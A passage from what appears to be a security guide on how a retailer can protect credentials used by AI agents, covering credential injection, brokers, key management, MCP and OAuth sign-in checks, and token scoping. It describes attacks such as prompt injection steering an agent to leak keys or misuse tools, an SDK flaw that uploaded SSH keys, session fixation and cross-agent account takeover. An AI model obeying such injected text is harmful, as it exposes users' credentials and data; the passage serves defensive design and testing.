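
The address check matters as much as the separation. Without it, an injected instruction could make the agent send a "refund" request to an attacker's server, and the component would include the key.

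Connector platforms that forward calls work this way, and so does the gateway that Kumar and colleagues built. A company can also get the same protection without hiring anyone. The retailer's own integration provides it if the function behind `issue_refund` runs in a separate process whose memory and files the agent's program cannot read.

Credential injection, like any other way of hiding a token from the model, does not stop an attacker from using text to make the agent misuse its tools.

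### Injection or short-lived tokens

*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) sets out a fuller design, in which a broker stands between agents and the credentials they need. Hartman, who works at the security training organisation SANS Institute, submitted it in March 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it lapses after six months unless the author renews it. In late August the IETF's tracker listed only the first version, which no working group had adopted and which was due to expire on 30 September 2026. It is unclear whether Hartman has renewed it since. A supplier that claims to implement CB4A is therefore following one person's proposal rather than a standard.

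The broker has two parts. A policy decision point approves or rejects each request and never handles credentials. A credential delivery point issues credentials, but only after it receives a signed approval from the decision point. An attacker who breaks into the decision point therefore can't copy the stored credentials, but could still sign approvals. If the attacker also controlled an agent, they could have the delivery point issue that agent one token after another.

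The agent gives a reason with each request, such as "post weekly standup summary". The decision point has to ignore this reason because anyone who steers the model could fake it. It bases its decision on the agent's identity, the requested action and the agent's past behaviour, and stores the reason for investigators.

Hartman describes three ways in which the broker can give an agent access.

| Model | What the agent receives | Path to the application | Main weakness |
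|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | No credential for the application | Through the broker, which injects the credential | Each call makes an extra hop, and all calls fail if the broker does |
| Short-lived token | A narrow token that lasts seconds or minutes | Direct | The agent holds a working credential, and the application must support such tokens |
| Long-lived key with scheduled revocation | The real key | Direct | The key stays valid if revocation fails |

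Hartman recommends short-lived tokens for applications that can issue them and the proxy for the rest. He advises against handing over long-lived keys in any new integration.

Hartman would also bind the token to a cryptographic key, using a standard called DPoP, so that a stolen token is useless. The agent's program generates a pair of keys and gives the public one to the broker, which ties the token to it. The program then signs every request with the private key, and the application checks both the token and the signature. If an injected instruction makes the model reveal the token, the attacker still lacks the private key needed to sign requests.

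Posta, in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, reverses Hartman's preference and argues that most companies should use the proxy first. His reason is that even a five-minute token is a reusable secret inside a system that nobody trusts with secrets, and only injection removes it. He adds that binding works only if the application checks the signature on every request, which he says does not happen for GitHub's personal access tokens, API keys or the great majority of OAuth tokens for business software.

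Posta's company, Solo.io, sells a gateway that uses injection, but his point about applications is easy to verify for any given one. He also concedes that bound tokens would work if every application checked them, so the disagreement is mostly about what today's applications support. The retailer's choice depends on whether each of its four applications can issue a token that lasts minutes and check a signature sent with it. If the payments service can do neither, the retailer needs injection for payments.

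Where an application does support bound tokens, the broker issues a token and takes no part in later calls, so it doesn't slow them down or see customers' data. The broker's programmers also don't have to handle the request format of each application.

The agent's side of the gateway still holds something worth stealing, although Posta writes that it doesn't. In his design, the program that runs the agent sends the worker's company sign-in token with each call, and the gateway uses it to decide whose credential to inject. A thief who copied that token could send calls through the gateway until the token expired, and could refund orders using the payments key without ever seeing it. The retailer would have to keep the sign-in token short-lived too, or accept it only from its own network.

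### Two tests of injection

Kenney and colleagues tested injection in their employer's product, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. They ran code in the product's sandbox, the closed environment where it executes agents' code, with one connector at a time, either for GitHub or for FRED, the economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They fixed the expected result of each probe in advance.

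The code examined 20 environment variables and 12 places where programs commonly keep credentials, and found no secret. It then called GitHub without a key, and GitHub answered as though the call had one, so the product must have added it. The code also called three echo services, which send back a copy of each request, and none of the copies contained a credential. OpenAI's interface rejected a call because it had no key, which showed that the product hadn't attached the GitHub credential to it. The code also tried two addresses from which cloud machines can obtain credentials of their own, and could reach neither. All 16 probes, in seven control domains, had the expected result.

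The FRED connector did not work because its settings put the key in a header. FRED requires the key in the web address, so it rejected the call. No secret leaked, and Kenney and colleagues scored function separately from security, so the failure does not lower the 16 out of 16. It does show that someone must still get each application's format right when credentials are stored centrally.

Even if the 16 probes had been a random sample of all possible attacks, 16 passes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 17%. The sample wasn't random, because people who sell the product chose the probes. Kenney and colleagues did not test whether a redirect could send the credential to another address, and they did not examine the product's encryption or the separation between its customers. The experiment is decent evidence that code in the sandbox could not find the key in the usual places,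 but it provides no evidence about the store's safety.

They rated each risk before and after adding the vault by multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The rating for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, and the rating for prompt injection fell from 25 to 12. The rating for a connector with too many privileges fell only from 20 to 15, because a token that can write to an application can still do so when a vault holds it. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but the raters had a commercial reason to overstate the vault's benefits, so the small improvement for over-privileged connectors is believable.

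*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) also limits the form of each request. Its broker runs on the same machine as the agent. The agent first asks for permission to make one kind of request and receives a handle, which works only in that session and for a limited time and number of calls. The broker checks each request's method, address, path and fields against what the handle permits before adding the key. The retailer could use this to let its agent send only refund requests, so an injected instruction could not make the agent change the account that receives the retailer's money. The broker could check that the refund amount is a number, but not that 35 euros is the correct amount.

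Jin and colleagues compared this design with two baseline systems in which the agent held its secrets directly. When a scripted prompt asked for an API key, both baselines disclosed it every time. CapSeal never did, as expected, since its agent doesn't have the key. No system leaked a key for SSH, the protocol for logging in to remote machines.

The more interesting test checked whether a prompt could get the agent to use its credentials at a forbidden address or for a forbidden command. No system allowed this, not even the baselines without CapSeal's checks. The attacks were evidently too weak, so the test gives no evidence that CapSeal's limits prevent misuse.

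The measurements of delay are more useful. CapSeal added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to a web request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command, too little for a customer waiting for a refund to notice. These figures are for a broker on the same machine with nearby test servers. A platform in another data centre would add a trip across the internet to every call.

### When an attacker controls the store

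Injection keeps secrets away from agents but gathers them in one place, which attracts attackers. OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, ran a service called Console that stored teams' keys for AI models and added them to members' requests, so members never saw the keys. In October 2026 someone got into an old system that OpenCode was shutting down and may have copied the stored keys. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the breach affected 1.4% of Console users.

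Self-hosted gateways are exposed too. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that companies can run themselves to hold their keys for AI models. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) reports that an attacker released a malicious version on 21 October 2026. The attacker's access began with a master key published by mistake in May. The malicious version was available for under two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times. Its malware queried the gateway's table of stored credentials. Companies that ran LiteLLM themselves didn't have to give their keys to a platform, but they still depended on the gateway's developers.

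Encryption "at rest" does little against such an attack, because the store's own process has to decrypt tokens in order to use them. What matters is how much of the store an attacker who controls that process can read. Posta, in the second part of *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, compares three arrangements on this point, all based on envelope encryption. This method uses a data key for each token and a master key that protects the data keys. To save a token, the store takes these steps:

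1. It generates a new random data key.
2. It encrypts the token with the data key.
3. It encrypts the data key with the master key, or asks another system that holds the master key to do so.
4. It saves the encrypted token and the encrypted data key together, and discards the readable data key.

When the store needs the token later, the master key decrypts the data key, and the data key decrypts the token. The master key encrypts and decrypts only the 32-byte data keys, so it can stay in a separate system that never receives a token.

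In Posta's design, the encryption also ties each data key to one worker and one application, so decryption fails if an attacker copies one worker's encrypted token into another's row. The drawback is that if the retailer's sign-in system changes its identifiers for staff, their stored tokens can't be decrypted and they have to reconnect their applications.

The easiest place to keep the master key is beside the data, for example in the settings of the cluster that runs the store. A thief who steals only a copy of the database cannot read it. But the store's process loads the master key when it starts, so an attacker who controls the process can copy both the key and the data and decrypt every token on another computer, without leaving a record. Posta would allow this arrangement only for simple demonstrations, although it is the default in his own company's product.

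A key management service (KMS), which the large cloud companies offer, holds the master key and never releases it. Each time the store needs a token, it sends the service an encrypted data key, which the service decrypts, logging the request. An attacker who controls the store can't steal the master key, and the retailer can withdraw the store's permission to use the service at any time. Until then, the attacker can keep having data keys decrypted. Posta acknowledges that a KMS makes this theft visible but does not prevent it.

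The visibility is more useful when the store is large, because decrypting everything takes longer. At 100 requests a second, an attacker could decrypt the retailer's 160 sets of tokens in 1.6 seconds, but would need nearly five hours to get through the roughly 1.7 million connections that Composio held in May. A platform with a good alarm could stop such an attack partway. The retailer could not react in time, but it could still use its log to identify which tokens to revoke. An attacker could also go faster, since Posta describes the limits on such requests as high. He suggests planting fake entries in the store, so that any attempt to decrypt one sets off an alarm.

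To prevent mass decryption, the retailer would have to remove the store's standing permission to use the master key. Posta does this with a separate broker, which holds no tokens and cannot decrypt anything. A refund would then involve these steps:

1. The gateway sends the store the worker's sign-in token, with a signed proof that the request is new. The proof works once and expires after about 30 seconds.
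2. The store passes both to the broker.
3. The broker verifies them, applies the retailer's rules and asks the KMS for a short-lived grant, which covers only this worker's credential for the payments service.
4. The store presents the grant to the KMS, which decrypts that one data key.

An attacker who controls only the store can't forge the gateway's signature, so they can't get grants for workers who are not using the agent. The KMS could not enforce this alone, because it can identify the store as the caller but not the worker the store is acting for. If the attacker also takes over the broker, they can get a grant for any worker, and the retailer can again see the theft but not stop it.

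The broker also needs to be separate from the store in practice. The Klue attacker worked by changing source code, and if the retailer's developers install the store and the broker from the same GitHub organisation, an attacker who can change the code of one can probably change the code of the other.

None of these arrangements protects a token while the store is using it. An attacker who stays in the store can copy each token when a real request uses it. If all 40 support workers use all four applications every day, this attacker would have nearly every token within a day, about as long as the Klue breach lasted. The broker therefore helps most when the theft is quick, and it best protects tokens that people seldom use.

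| Where the master key is | Thief with only a copy of the database | Attacker who controls the store's process | Record of the theft | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the data | Reads nothing | Reads every token, even after leaving | None | Almost none |
| In a key management service | Reads nothing | Reads every token until somebody withdraws permission | Each decryption | A call to the service for each decryption; permissions and alarms to maintain |
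| In a key management service, with a broker that authorises each decryption | Reads nothing | Reads tokens as real requests use them | Each approval and decryption | Calls to the broker and the service; another component to run and secure |

Posta gives no figures for the added delay. Developers can reduce it by keeping decrypted tokens in memory between calls, but an attacker can then read those tokens without going through the KMS or the broker. Posta has also found that the grants stop working well at large scale, and now prefers a variant. Unattended jobs are also difficult because no worker has signed in. If the retailer processes refunds overnight, the broker would need a separate rule for that job, which an attacker might also be able to use.

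For a retailer with 160 sets of tokens and one small team, a KMS is probably enough. It puts the master key out of reach with little work, and a broker run by the same few people would add less protection than it is designed to provide. A platform that holds tokens for thousands of companies has much more reason to use a broker.

### Customer-managed keys and Composio's redesign

Some connector platforms let each customer own the master key. For example, Metorial's *Bring your own KMS keys* (2026) describes encryption under keys that "only you control", with a log of every operation on a protected secret. Who can read the tokens still depends on whose computers decrypt them. If the platform's servers do, the customer can check the log and disable the key, but an attacker who controls those servers can read tokens until the customer disables it.

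Composio goes further by offering customers custody of their own encryption keys. It promised this option in its bulletin on the May 2026 breach, and O'Leary wrote in September that it had shipped, though customers have to request it by email. The customer runs a small program, a proxy, in its own cloud account and keeps the master key in its own KMS. According to O'Leary, the proxy is the only component that handles readable tokens. If this is right, an attacker who ran code on Composio's servers, as the one in May did, would find no readable tokens there.

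Composio still runs the control plane, the part of the system that directs the calls. An attacker who controlled it could not copy the retailer's payments token, but might be able to make the proxy issue refunds with it. O'Leary does not describe any checks by the proxy on the instructions it receives. He also claims that every credential "goes dead immediately" when the customer revokes the master key. That is true of the encrypted copies in the store, but a token copied earlier still works until the application itself cancels it.

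Customers who don't ask for this option get an arrangement much like the KMS one above. Composio keeps the master key in Amazon's KMS. It decrypts a credential only for the duration of a call, and runs each call in its own temporary container. Customer projects have separate keys, but these would not stop an attacker who controlled a service with permission to decrypt for all projects. O'Leary does not say whether Composio has such a service.

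The redesign also limits what a thief can do with a customer's API key for the platform. Composio's interface could previously return a user's raw access token, but since the breach it withholds tokens from everyone. A thief with the API key can no longer obtain the tokens, but can still make calls through the platform unless the customer has restricted the key to its own network addresses. Composio now stores these API keys only as hashes, which are one-way fingerprints. If it also hashes the keys in every cache, an attacker who reached a cache like the one holding 5,241 keys in May would get no usable keys.

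All of this is Composio's own account, and Composio's *Security overview* repeats parts of it without adding outside evidence. O'Leary writes that an auditor has issued a SOC 2 Type II report, which covers whether a company followed its stated controls over a period, and that AppSecure carried out a penetration test. Composio says that it has fixed every critical and high-severity finding from the test and that the fixes passed a second check. O'Leary also names Latacora, but it helps to run Composio's security programme, so it is an adviser and not an independent reviewer. In an update on the incident, Composio also advertises dated results of independent reviews, which a customer should ask to see in full.

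AppSecure tested the web application, the developer interfaces and the two software development kits (SDKs), the packages of code that customers install. The attacker in May came in through an internal monitoring agent and reached the sandbox that executes tool calls. O'Leary's list of what AppSecure tested doesn't include either of these or the customer-managed proxy. For the parts that failed in May, O'Leary's post offers mainly the company's own assurance that they are now safe.

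An SDK can also leak secrets that never entered the platform's store. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59807* (2026), published in July by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in Composio's SDK. An attacker could use prompt injection to make Composio's command-line tool upload files from the user's computer, including private SSH keys, to storage the attacker controlled. INCIBE rates the flaw's severity 8.9 out of 10, and Composio fixed it in a later version. Better encryption on Composio's servers would not have protected these files, because they were on the user's computer.

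Customer-managed keys are worth having if a company already wants a platform for its many connectors, but they require a cloud account, a KMS and someone to keep the proxy running. A retailer that has all of these could use a KMS to protect its own store just as well, so its reason for choosing Composio would have to be avoiding the work of maintaining connectors rather than getting safer storage.

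### Questions for a platform and for one's own engineers

A platform's security team should be able to answer these questions in writing:

- Which of your services can decrypt our tokens, and can any of them decrypt every customer's tokens without approval from a second system? The name of an encryption algorithm does not answer this.
- If we own the master key, whose computers decrypt the tokens, and what do they check before they carry out a call?
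- What could a thief do with our API key for your platform, and from which network addresses?
- Which people and programs can change the code that runs where you attach credentials? The answer should cover monitoring agents and the systems that build and install your software.
- Which systems did outside testers attack, and on what date? Did they also start from inside your network, as an intruder with a first foothold would?

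The retailer's own engineers can test some of this directly. They can repeat the simpler Corvic probes from inside the agent's process: print the environment variables, search the usual places for credentials, and use the integration to call an echo service. If a key turns up in any of the results, an attacker who steers the agent could probably get it too. The engineers should also be able to answer the following:

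- Who can read the master key, including from backups?
- Does any program keep decrypted tokens in memory between calls, and for how long?
- How many decryptions does the store make in a normal hour, and who gets a message when it makes ten times as many?
- If one of the software packages we install turned malicious tonight, which credentials could it read before anyone came to work?

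## Setting up connections so that tokens cannot be misdirected

Encryption doesn't protect a worker's token if the platform has linked it to an attacker's account. This can happen while she is connecting an application, because her browser, the agent's program, the platform and the application each handle only part of the sign-in. OAuth includes checks to confirm that these parts belong to the same sign-in. If a developer leaves out a check, the connection still works in ordinary use, so the fault can go unnoticed until somebody exploits it.

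### The sign-in, step by step

Suppose a support worker connects her assistant to a payments service that runs its own MCP server. In OAuth's terms, the program that runs the assistant is the client, and the system that signs her in and issues tokens is the authorization server. The steps below follow the 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), which WorkOS (2026) describes as current in September.

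1. The client sends the MCP server a request without a token. The server refuses it and returns the address of a document that names its authorization server.
2. The client reads the authorization server's description of itself and records its identifier, called the issuer.
3. The client creates a random secret, the verifier, and computes a hash of it, the challenge. It also creates a random value called the state.
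4. The client opens the worker's browser at the authorization server. The link contains the client's ID, the challenge, the state, the redirect address to which the browser should return, and the address of the MCP server that the token is for.
5. The worker signs in and approves. The authorization server sends her browser to the redirect address with a code, the state and, if it supports this, its issuer identifier.
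6. The client checks the state and the issuer. It then sends the code and the verifier to the authorization server, which returns an access token.
7. The client presents the token with each request, and the MCP server checks that the token is meant for it.

| Check | Who makes it | What it ties together | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Client | The code and the browser session that began the sign-in | An attacker's code could end up in the worker's session, so that she works in the attacker's account |
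| Proof key (PKCE) | Authorization server | The code and the program that asked for it | Anyone who intercepts the code could exchange it for a token |
| Redirect address | Authorization server | The code and the address the client registered | The browser could deliver the code to an attacker's site |
| Issuer | Client | The code and the authorization server that issued it | The client could send one application's code to a hostile server |
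| Audience | MCP server | The token and the server it is for | A token for one server would also work at another |

In Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE), the authorization server stores the challenge, a hash of the client's secret verifier, with the authorization code. When the client sends the verifier, the server hashes it and compares the result with the challenge. An attacker can't feasibly work out the verifier from the hash, so intercepting the code alone is useless. An older method called "plain" uses the verifier itself as the challenge, which reveals the secret to anyone who can read the link. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to use the hash wherever they can, and to stop if the authorization server doesn't list support for PKCE.

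PKCE only proves that the same program started and finished the sign-in. An attacker who starts a sign-in and persuades the worker to complete it already has the verifier, so the PKCE check passes. The authorization server therefore also has to check that the redirect address exactly matches the registered one. The specification requires PKCE, the redirect check and the audience check, but only recommends the state check, so a reviewer should ask about state separately.

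### What changed after November 2025

The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which compares the July revision with that of November 2025, lists the issuer check among the additions. The check prevents the mix-up attack, in which a client uses several authorization servers and an attacker controls one of them. The attacker tricks the client into treating an honest server's authorization code as if it came from the hostile server, so the client sends the code there and the attacker can collect it. To prevent this, the client compares the issuer in the response with the one it recorded earlier, and the two must match character for character.

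Authorization servers don't yet have to send the issuer, which leaves a gap in the protection. If a response arrives without the issuer, the client must reject it if the server has announced that it sends one. Otherwise, the client continues without the check. The specification's editors expect a later revision to make the issuer compulsory.

The July revision also ties a client's own credentials to the authorization server that issued them. If an MCP server moves to a different authorization server, the client has to register again and must not present its old credentials to the new one.

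The revision also deprecates dynamic client registration, which lets a client program register itself with an authorization server by sending a name and its redirect addresses, often without anyone's approval. The preferred replacement is the client ID metadata document. The client uses a web address as its ID, and the authorization server fetches a document from that address listing the client's redirect addresses. An attacker can publish such a document too, but only on a domain they control.

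This works less well for programs on a worker's own computer, which receive the code at a local address that another program could also use. The authorization server must therefore show the host name of the redirect address when it asks for approval. Dynamic registration will remain in the specification until at least July 2027, because the project keeps deprecated features for at least twelve months.

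### How often public servers omit the checks

Dynamic registration was the most common source of the flaws that Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They used FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, to find 28,715 possible MCP servers, and sent each an opening MCP message. Of these, 7,973 replied as working servers. Two researchers reviewed a random sample of 100 of those that replied and found that only one was not an MCP server.

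About 41% of the working servers offered their tools without any authentication, 29% used fixed keys and 30% used OAuth. The lack of authentication is probably less serious than the 41% suggests, because most of the open servers the researchers looked at were tests or demonstrations. But one was a company's internal customer database, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

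For the detailed tests, Zhou and colleagues started with the 1,118 OAuth servers that advertised dynamic registration, since they could connect to these without arranging access by hand. They removed duplicates, servers that failed, and 316 that had strict enterprise access controls, which left 119. They then signed in to each with their own accounts, recorded the traffic, altered some requests and confirmed every flaw by hand.

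| Flaw | Servers, out of 119 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can register a client with any redirect address | 114 | 95.8% |
| A client can omit PKCE or use the "plain" method | 81 | 68.1% |
| The consent page does not show the redirect address | 72 | 60.5% |
| The server does not match the redirect address strictly | 28 | 23.5% |
| The server accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 | 10.1% |
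| The MCP server requires PKCE but does not use it with the application behind it | 12 | 10.1% |
| An attacker can alter a return address stored inside the state | 7 | 5.9% |
| A code works more than once | 6 | 5.0% |
| The state is missing or predictable | 3 | 2.5% |

Every server had at least one flaw. The paper gives a total of 325 flaws, but its counts for the nine types add up to 335, so the total is approximate. The selection of servers is a bigger obstacle to generalising. All 119 allowed dynamic registration, so it isn't surprising that nearly all had a flaw in that feature, and the result is weak evidence about the 1,310 OAuth servers that didn't advertise it. Excluding servers with strict access controls probably also made the sample look worse than the average business deployment.

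Even with open registration, an attacker can get a token only if a worker follows a link and approves the request. The consent page is the worker's chance to notice that the code will go to an unfamiliar address. At least 67 of the 119 servers both let anyone register any address and hid that address from the user, because groups of 114 and 72 servers must overlap by at least 67.

Zhou and colleagues want servers to enforce PKCE, which would stop an eavesdropper from using a code stolen from a legitimate sign-in. But in one of their cases, where a server accepted both an altered redirect address and a request without PKCE, enforcing it would help less than they suggest. An attacker who writes the whole link can include their own challenge and keep the verifier needed to redeem the code. Strict matching of the redirect address would have fixed that vulnerability.

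### Why a server must not forward the token it receives

Suppose the worker's assistant connects to the retailer's gateway instead, and the gateway has to call the payments service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification forbids the gateway from forwarding the assistant's token, a practice called token passthrough, even though this is the easiest design to build. An MCP server must reject any token issued for another service, and must not send the token it received to the application behind it.

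For example, suppose the worker also uses a parcel-tracking firm's MCP server, and both that firm and the payments service accept tokens from the same authorization server. If each accepted any valid token from the authorization server, the tracking firm, or an intruder in its systems, could take the token she sent it and use it to issue refunds. The payments service would accept the token because it is genuine and belongs to a real worker.

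Resource indicators (RFC 8707) let the client name the service a token is for. The client includes that service's address in a `resource` field when it asks for approval and again when it exchanges the code. The authorization server can then issue a token with that address as its audience, so the payments service can reject a token meant for the tracking firm.

Under these rules, the gateway needs its own token for the payments service. It can get one by acting as the client in a second sign-in, or by using token exchange, as Kumar and colleagues' gateway does. A refund then involves two tokens, and a thief who steals the assistant's token cannot use it directly with the payments service.

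Clients have been required to send the `resource` field since June 2025, but WorkOS lists both the field and the audience check among requirements that many developers still omit. Clients must send the field even to authorization servers that ignore it, and a token from such a server may have no useful audience. The retailer should therefore test whether a server rejects a token issued for another server, rather than ask whether the client sends the field. An audience limits where a token works, but not what the token permits there.

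### An intermediary that serves many users

A gateway or connector platform that holds tokens for many people can become a confused deputy if someone gets it to use one person's approval for another person or program.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how this can happen through three features that seem harmless separately. Suppose the retailer's gateway uses one fixed client ID at the payments service and lets any assistant register dynamically. A worker approves the gateway once, and the payments service stores a cookie in her browser so that she doesn't have to approve it again. An attacker then registers a program with the gateway and gets her to open a link. The payments service recognises the gateway's ID and the cookie, skips the consent screen and returns a code, which the gateway passes to the attacker's program. To prevent this, the gateway has to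 get the worker's consent for each newly registered program before it sends her to the payments service.

In their 2025 presentation, Luo and colleagues examined a further difficulty with connector platforms. In ordinary OAuth, the program that tracks who is signed in also starts the connection and receives the authorization code. With a platform, the retailer's software tracks which worker is signed in, but the platform receives the authorization code. OAuth has no standard for this division, so each platform has invented its own.

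The researchers reported 16 vulnerabilities of four types across seven services, including two run by Microsoft.

| Flaw | Number found | Whose approval goes astray | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session fixation | 5 | One user's approval goes to another user of the same agent | Check that the user who starts the sign-in also finishes it |
| Open redirect | 2 | One user's code goes to an attacker's web page | Match the final return address exactly, or keep it out of the user's browser |
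| Client ID confusion | 3 | Approval for one agent also covers an attacker's agent | Register a separate client for each agent |
| Cross-agent account takeover | 6 | A code for one agent's application goes to an attacker's agent | Use a different redirect address for each application in each agent, and check it on return |

Session fixation is the simplest of these. A dishonest support worker starts connecting the agent to the payments service, copies the link and sends it to her manager. If he opens it and approves the connection, or if the payments service approves it automatically because he has approved it before, the platform stores his token under her connection. Her agent can then issue refunds with his permissions. The state and the proof key are correct, because the platform created them for this sign-in and received them back.

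The platform can't detect the switch alone, because it doesn't know who is signed in to the retailer's site. Luo and colleagues propose adding a step after the approval, in which the platform sends the browser to a page on the retailer's site. The retailer's code checks which user is signed in and reports this to the platform, authenticating with its API key. The platform keeps the token only if that user started the connection. The retailer therefore still has to build and maintain this part, even if it hired the platform to avoid dealing with OAuth.

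A platform can get this remedy wrong too. Both open redirects were in Microsoft services that had the extra step but let an attacker change where it led. The researchers showed that an attacker could use one of them to steal Outlook mail. The step also doesn't work when staff use the agent through a chat app such as Slack or Telegram, because the browser can't easily return them to the same conversation. Microsoft's Copilot Studio asks those users to copy a PIN into the chat instead. Platforms can also show an additional consent screen, but Luo and colleagues consider it a weaker defence.

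Some MCP servers send users a link to connect another application, and these links can have the same problem. Luo and colleagues found it in the company Arcade's draft proposal for such links, and Arcade revised the draft after they reported the flaw. The Model Context Protocol (2025) added support for such links to its specification in November 2025.

Cross-agent account takeover exploits a platform that doesn't track which application a returned code belongs to. An attacker builds an agent on the same platform and adds a malicious application to it. The victim approves access to a legitimate application, but the platform sends the code to the attacker's server. In a test on Copilot Studio, the researchers used this flaw to sign in as a victim to an agent restricted to its owner's organisation. The victim only had to click one link. The attacker could then use any data and tools the agent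 made available to the victim.

An earlier version of the attack, described in the group's companion paper at the USENIX Security conference, required a malicious application in a platform's public marketplace. It exposed Outlook mail and secrets stored in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the flaw received a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. On a platform for building agents, the attacker doesn't need a marketplace, because the platform lets customers add their own applications.

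All seven services in the presentation's results had at least one flaw, but Luo and colleagues don't explain how they chose them or whether they tested others that passed. The results therefore can't be used to estimate the share of all platforms that are vulnerable. They do show that large companies make these mistakes and that some are slow to fix them. Eight of the 16 flaws had been fixed by the time of the presentation.

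To fix the last flaw, Luo and colleagues want a separate redirect address for each application, whereas MCP relies on the issuer check. MCP's *Recommend issuer claim for auth* explains that separate addresses are impossible with client ID metadata documents and burdensome to operate with dynamic registration. But the issuer check only works if the honest application's authorization server sends its issuer, and a platform that connects to a hundred ordinary business applications can't assume that all of them do. Separate addresses are the safer choice for such a platform because it can create them without waiting for the applications' makers.

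### Who registers the OAuth client

Before the retailer's agent can connect to an application, somebody has to register an OAuth client with that application. Platforms often offer a client they have already registered, which many customers' agents share. With this shared client, the retailer can start immediately, but the application can't distinguish the retailer's agent from any other agent that uses the same client ID.

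Client ID confusion is possible when agents on a platform share a client ID. When a worker approves the retailer's agent, the application records her approval for the shared client. If an attacker's agent on the same platform later sends her to the application, it may issue a code without asking her again. Luo and colleagues recommend that platforms share a client ID only among their own agents, and that outside developers register a separate client ID for each agent.

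| | Client registered by the platform | Client registered by the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Name on the consent screen | Usually the platform's | The retailer's |
| What an approval may cover | Any agent that uses the shared client | The retailer's agent |
| Who chooses the scopes on offer | The platform, within what it registered | The retailer |
| What an administrator can block | The platform's client, with every agent that uses it | The retailer's agent alone |
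| Work for the retailer | Almost none | A registration for each application, and a client secret to protect and replace |

By registering its own client, the retailer gains control over what workers see and approve, and can shut down the client without affecting the platform's other customers. The platform still exchanges the codes, so the retailer has to give it the client's secret, and the platform still stores the resulting tokens.

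The platform's client is good enough for a trial with test data. Before the agent can access real payments or the support mailbox, the retailer should register its own clients for those two applications. It can register clients for the help desk and customer database later, since four registrations are manageable. A software firm with a hundred connectors would find this harder, and could start with the applications where a misdirected token would do the most damage.

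### Keeping customers apart after sign-in

A server can receive the right token from the right person and still return someone else's data. In June 2025, the project management software company Asana warned customers that a bug in its own MCP server could have exposed one organisation's data to MCP users in others. Using a server run by the application's maker, as OpenAI advises, doesn't remove this risk, because a new MCP server is new code even if the application behind it has kept customers' data separate for years.

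*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, lists failures to isolate customers from one another separately from confused deputy attacks. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. OAuth's checks ensure that the token belongs to the right user, but the server's developers have to enforce the token's limits in every database query, cache and stored result.

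The July 2026 revision of MCP removed sessions from the protocol, so a server that has to remember something between calls gives the client a handle, which the client sends back as an ordinary tool argument. The model writes those arguments, so injected text could make it write another customer's handle. On every call, the server should also check that the handle belongs to the user identified in the token.

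### An acceptance test with two users and two applications

The retailer can test most of this in an afternoon. It needs two test users, Ana and Ben, each with a test account in the same two applications, preferably ones that accept tokens from the same authorization server. The tester puts a uniquely named record in each of the four accounts, then tries the following.

| Test | Result to expect |
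|---|---|
| Both users connect both applications and ask the agent for their records at the same time | Each sees only their own two records |
| Ana starts a connection, and Ben opens her link and approves it as himself | The platform stores no token, and Ana can't read Ben's record |
| Ana starts connecting the first application, and the tester returns a code from the second | The platform rejects the code without sending it anywhere |
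| The tester changes one character in the redirect address | The authorization server shows an error and sends no code |
| The tester tries to exchange a code without the verifier, then a fresh code twice | Only the first exchange of the fresh code succeeds |
| The tester sends the first application's token to the second | The second application rejects it |
| Ana's agent sends a request with Ben's connection number or handle | The server or platform refuses |
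| Ana connects the first application through a second test agent | A new consent screen appears and names the second agent |

If a platform never releases codes or tokens, the retailer can't run the tests that need them and should ask the platform's engineers to demonstrate those tests. It should also get the platform's permission before altering any requests. Wherever staff can reach the agent, the retailer should repeat the test in which Ben opens Ana's link, because a platform that checks the user on a website may not do so in a chat app.

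## Limiting what each token permits

Even when a token belongs to the right person, it can permit far more than the task needs. The retailer's agent needs only one customer's record to deal with a broken kettle, but its token may give it access to all 60,000. The number of records it can access depends first on whose account the token represents.

The retailer can create one service account for the agent in the customer database, and every request then has that account's rights, whichever worker asked. With delegated access, each worker connects her own account, and the agent's requests have her rights. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite an earlier publication's finding that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities.

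Suppose each support worker may see only the records of the 3,000 customers in her area. If an injected instruction misleads an agent that holds her token, the agent can read at most those records. That is a twentieth of what it could read through a service account with access to the whole database.

Delegation protects much less against a breach of the token store. The store holds 40 tokens, each giving access to 3,000 of the 60,000 records, so as few as 20 could cover the whole database. If every customer has at least one worker who may see their record, a thief with all 40 tokens can read every record. Even if the retailer had assigned each worker's customers at random, the 40 tokens would together cover about 87% of the records (1 − 0.95⁴⁰), or about 52,000.

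Delegated access can permit more than a service account does. If a manager may see every customer, so may the agent acting for her, while a service account that can only look up delivery dates permits less than any worker's token. An overnight job has no worker whose rights it could use, so it needs a service account anyway.

### The overlap rule

An agent should be able to do something only if all of the following allow it:

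- the user's own rights in the application
- the company's policy for the agent
- the scopes on the token
- the application's rules for the particular record

If each of these is a set of permitted operations on particular records, the agent can perform only the operations that appear in all four sets. The table applies this rule to one support worker, using invented limits. Of her 3,000 customers, 500 are businesses, and the database has locked the records of 20 private customers because of legal disputes.

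| | Reading customer records | Changing customer records | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's rights | Her 3,000 | Her 3,000 | Up to 200 euros |
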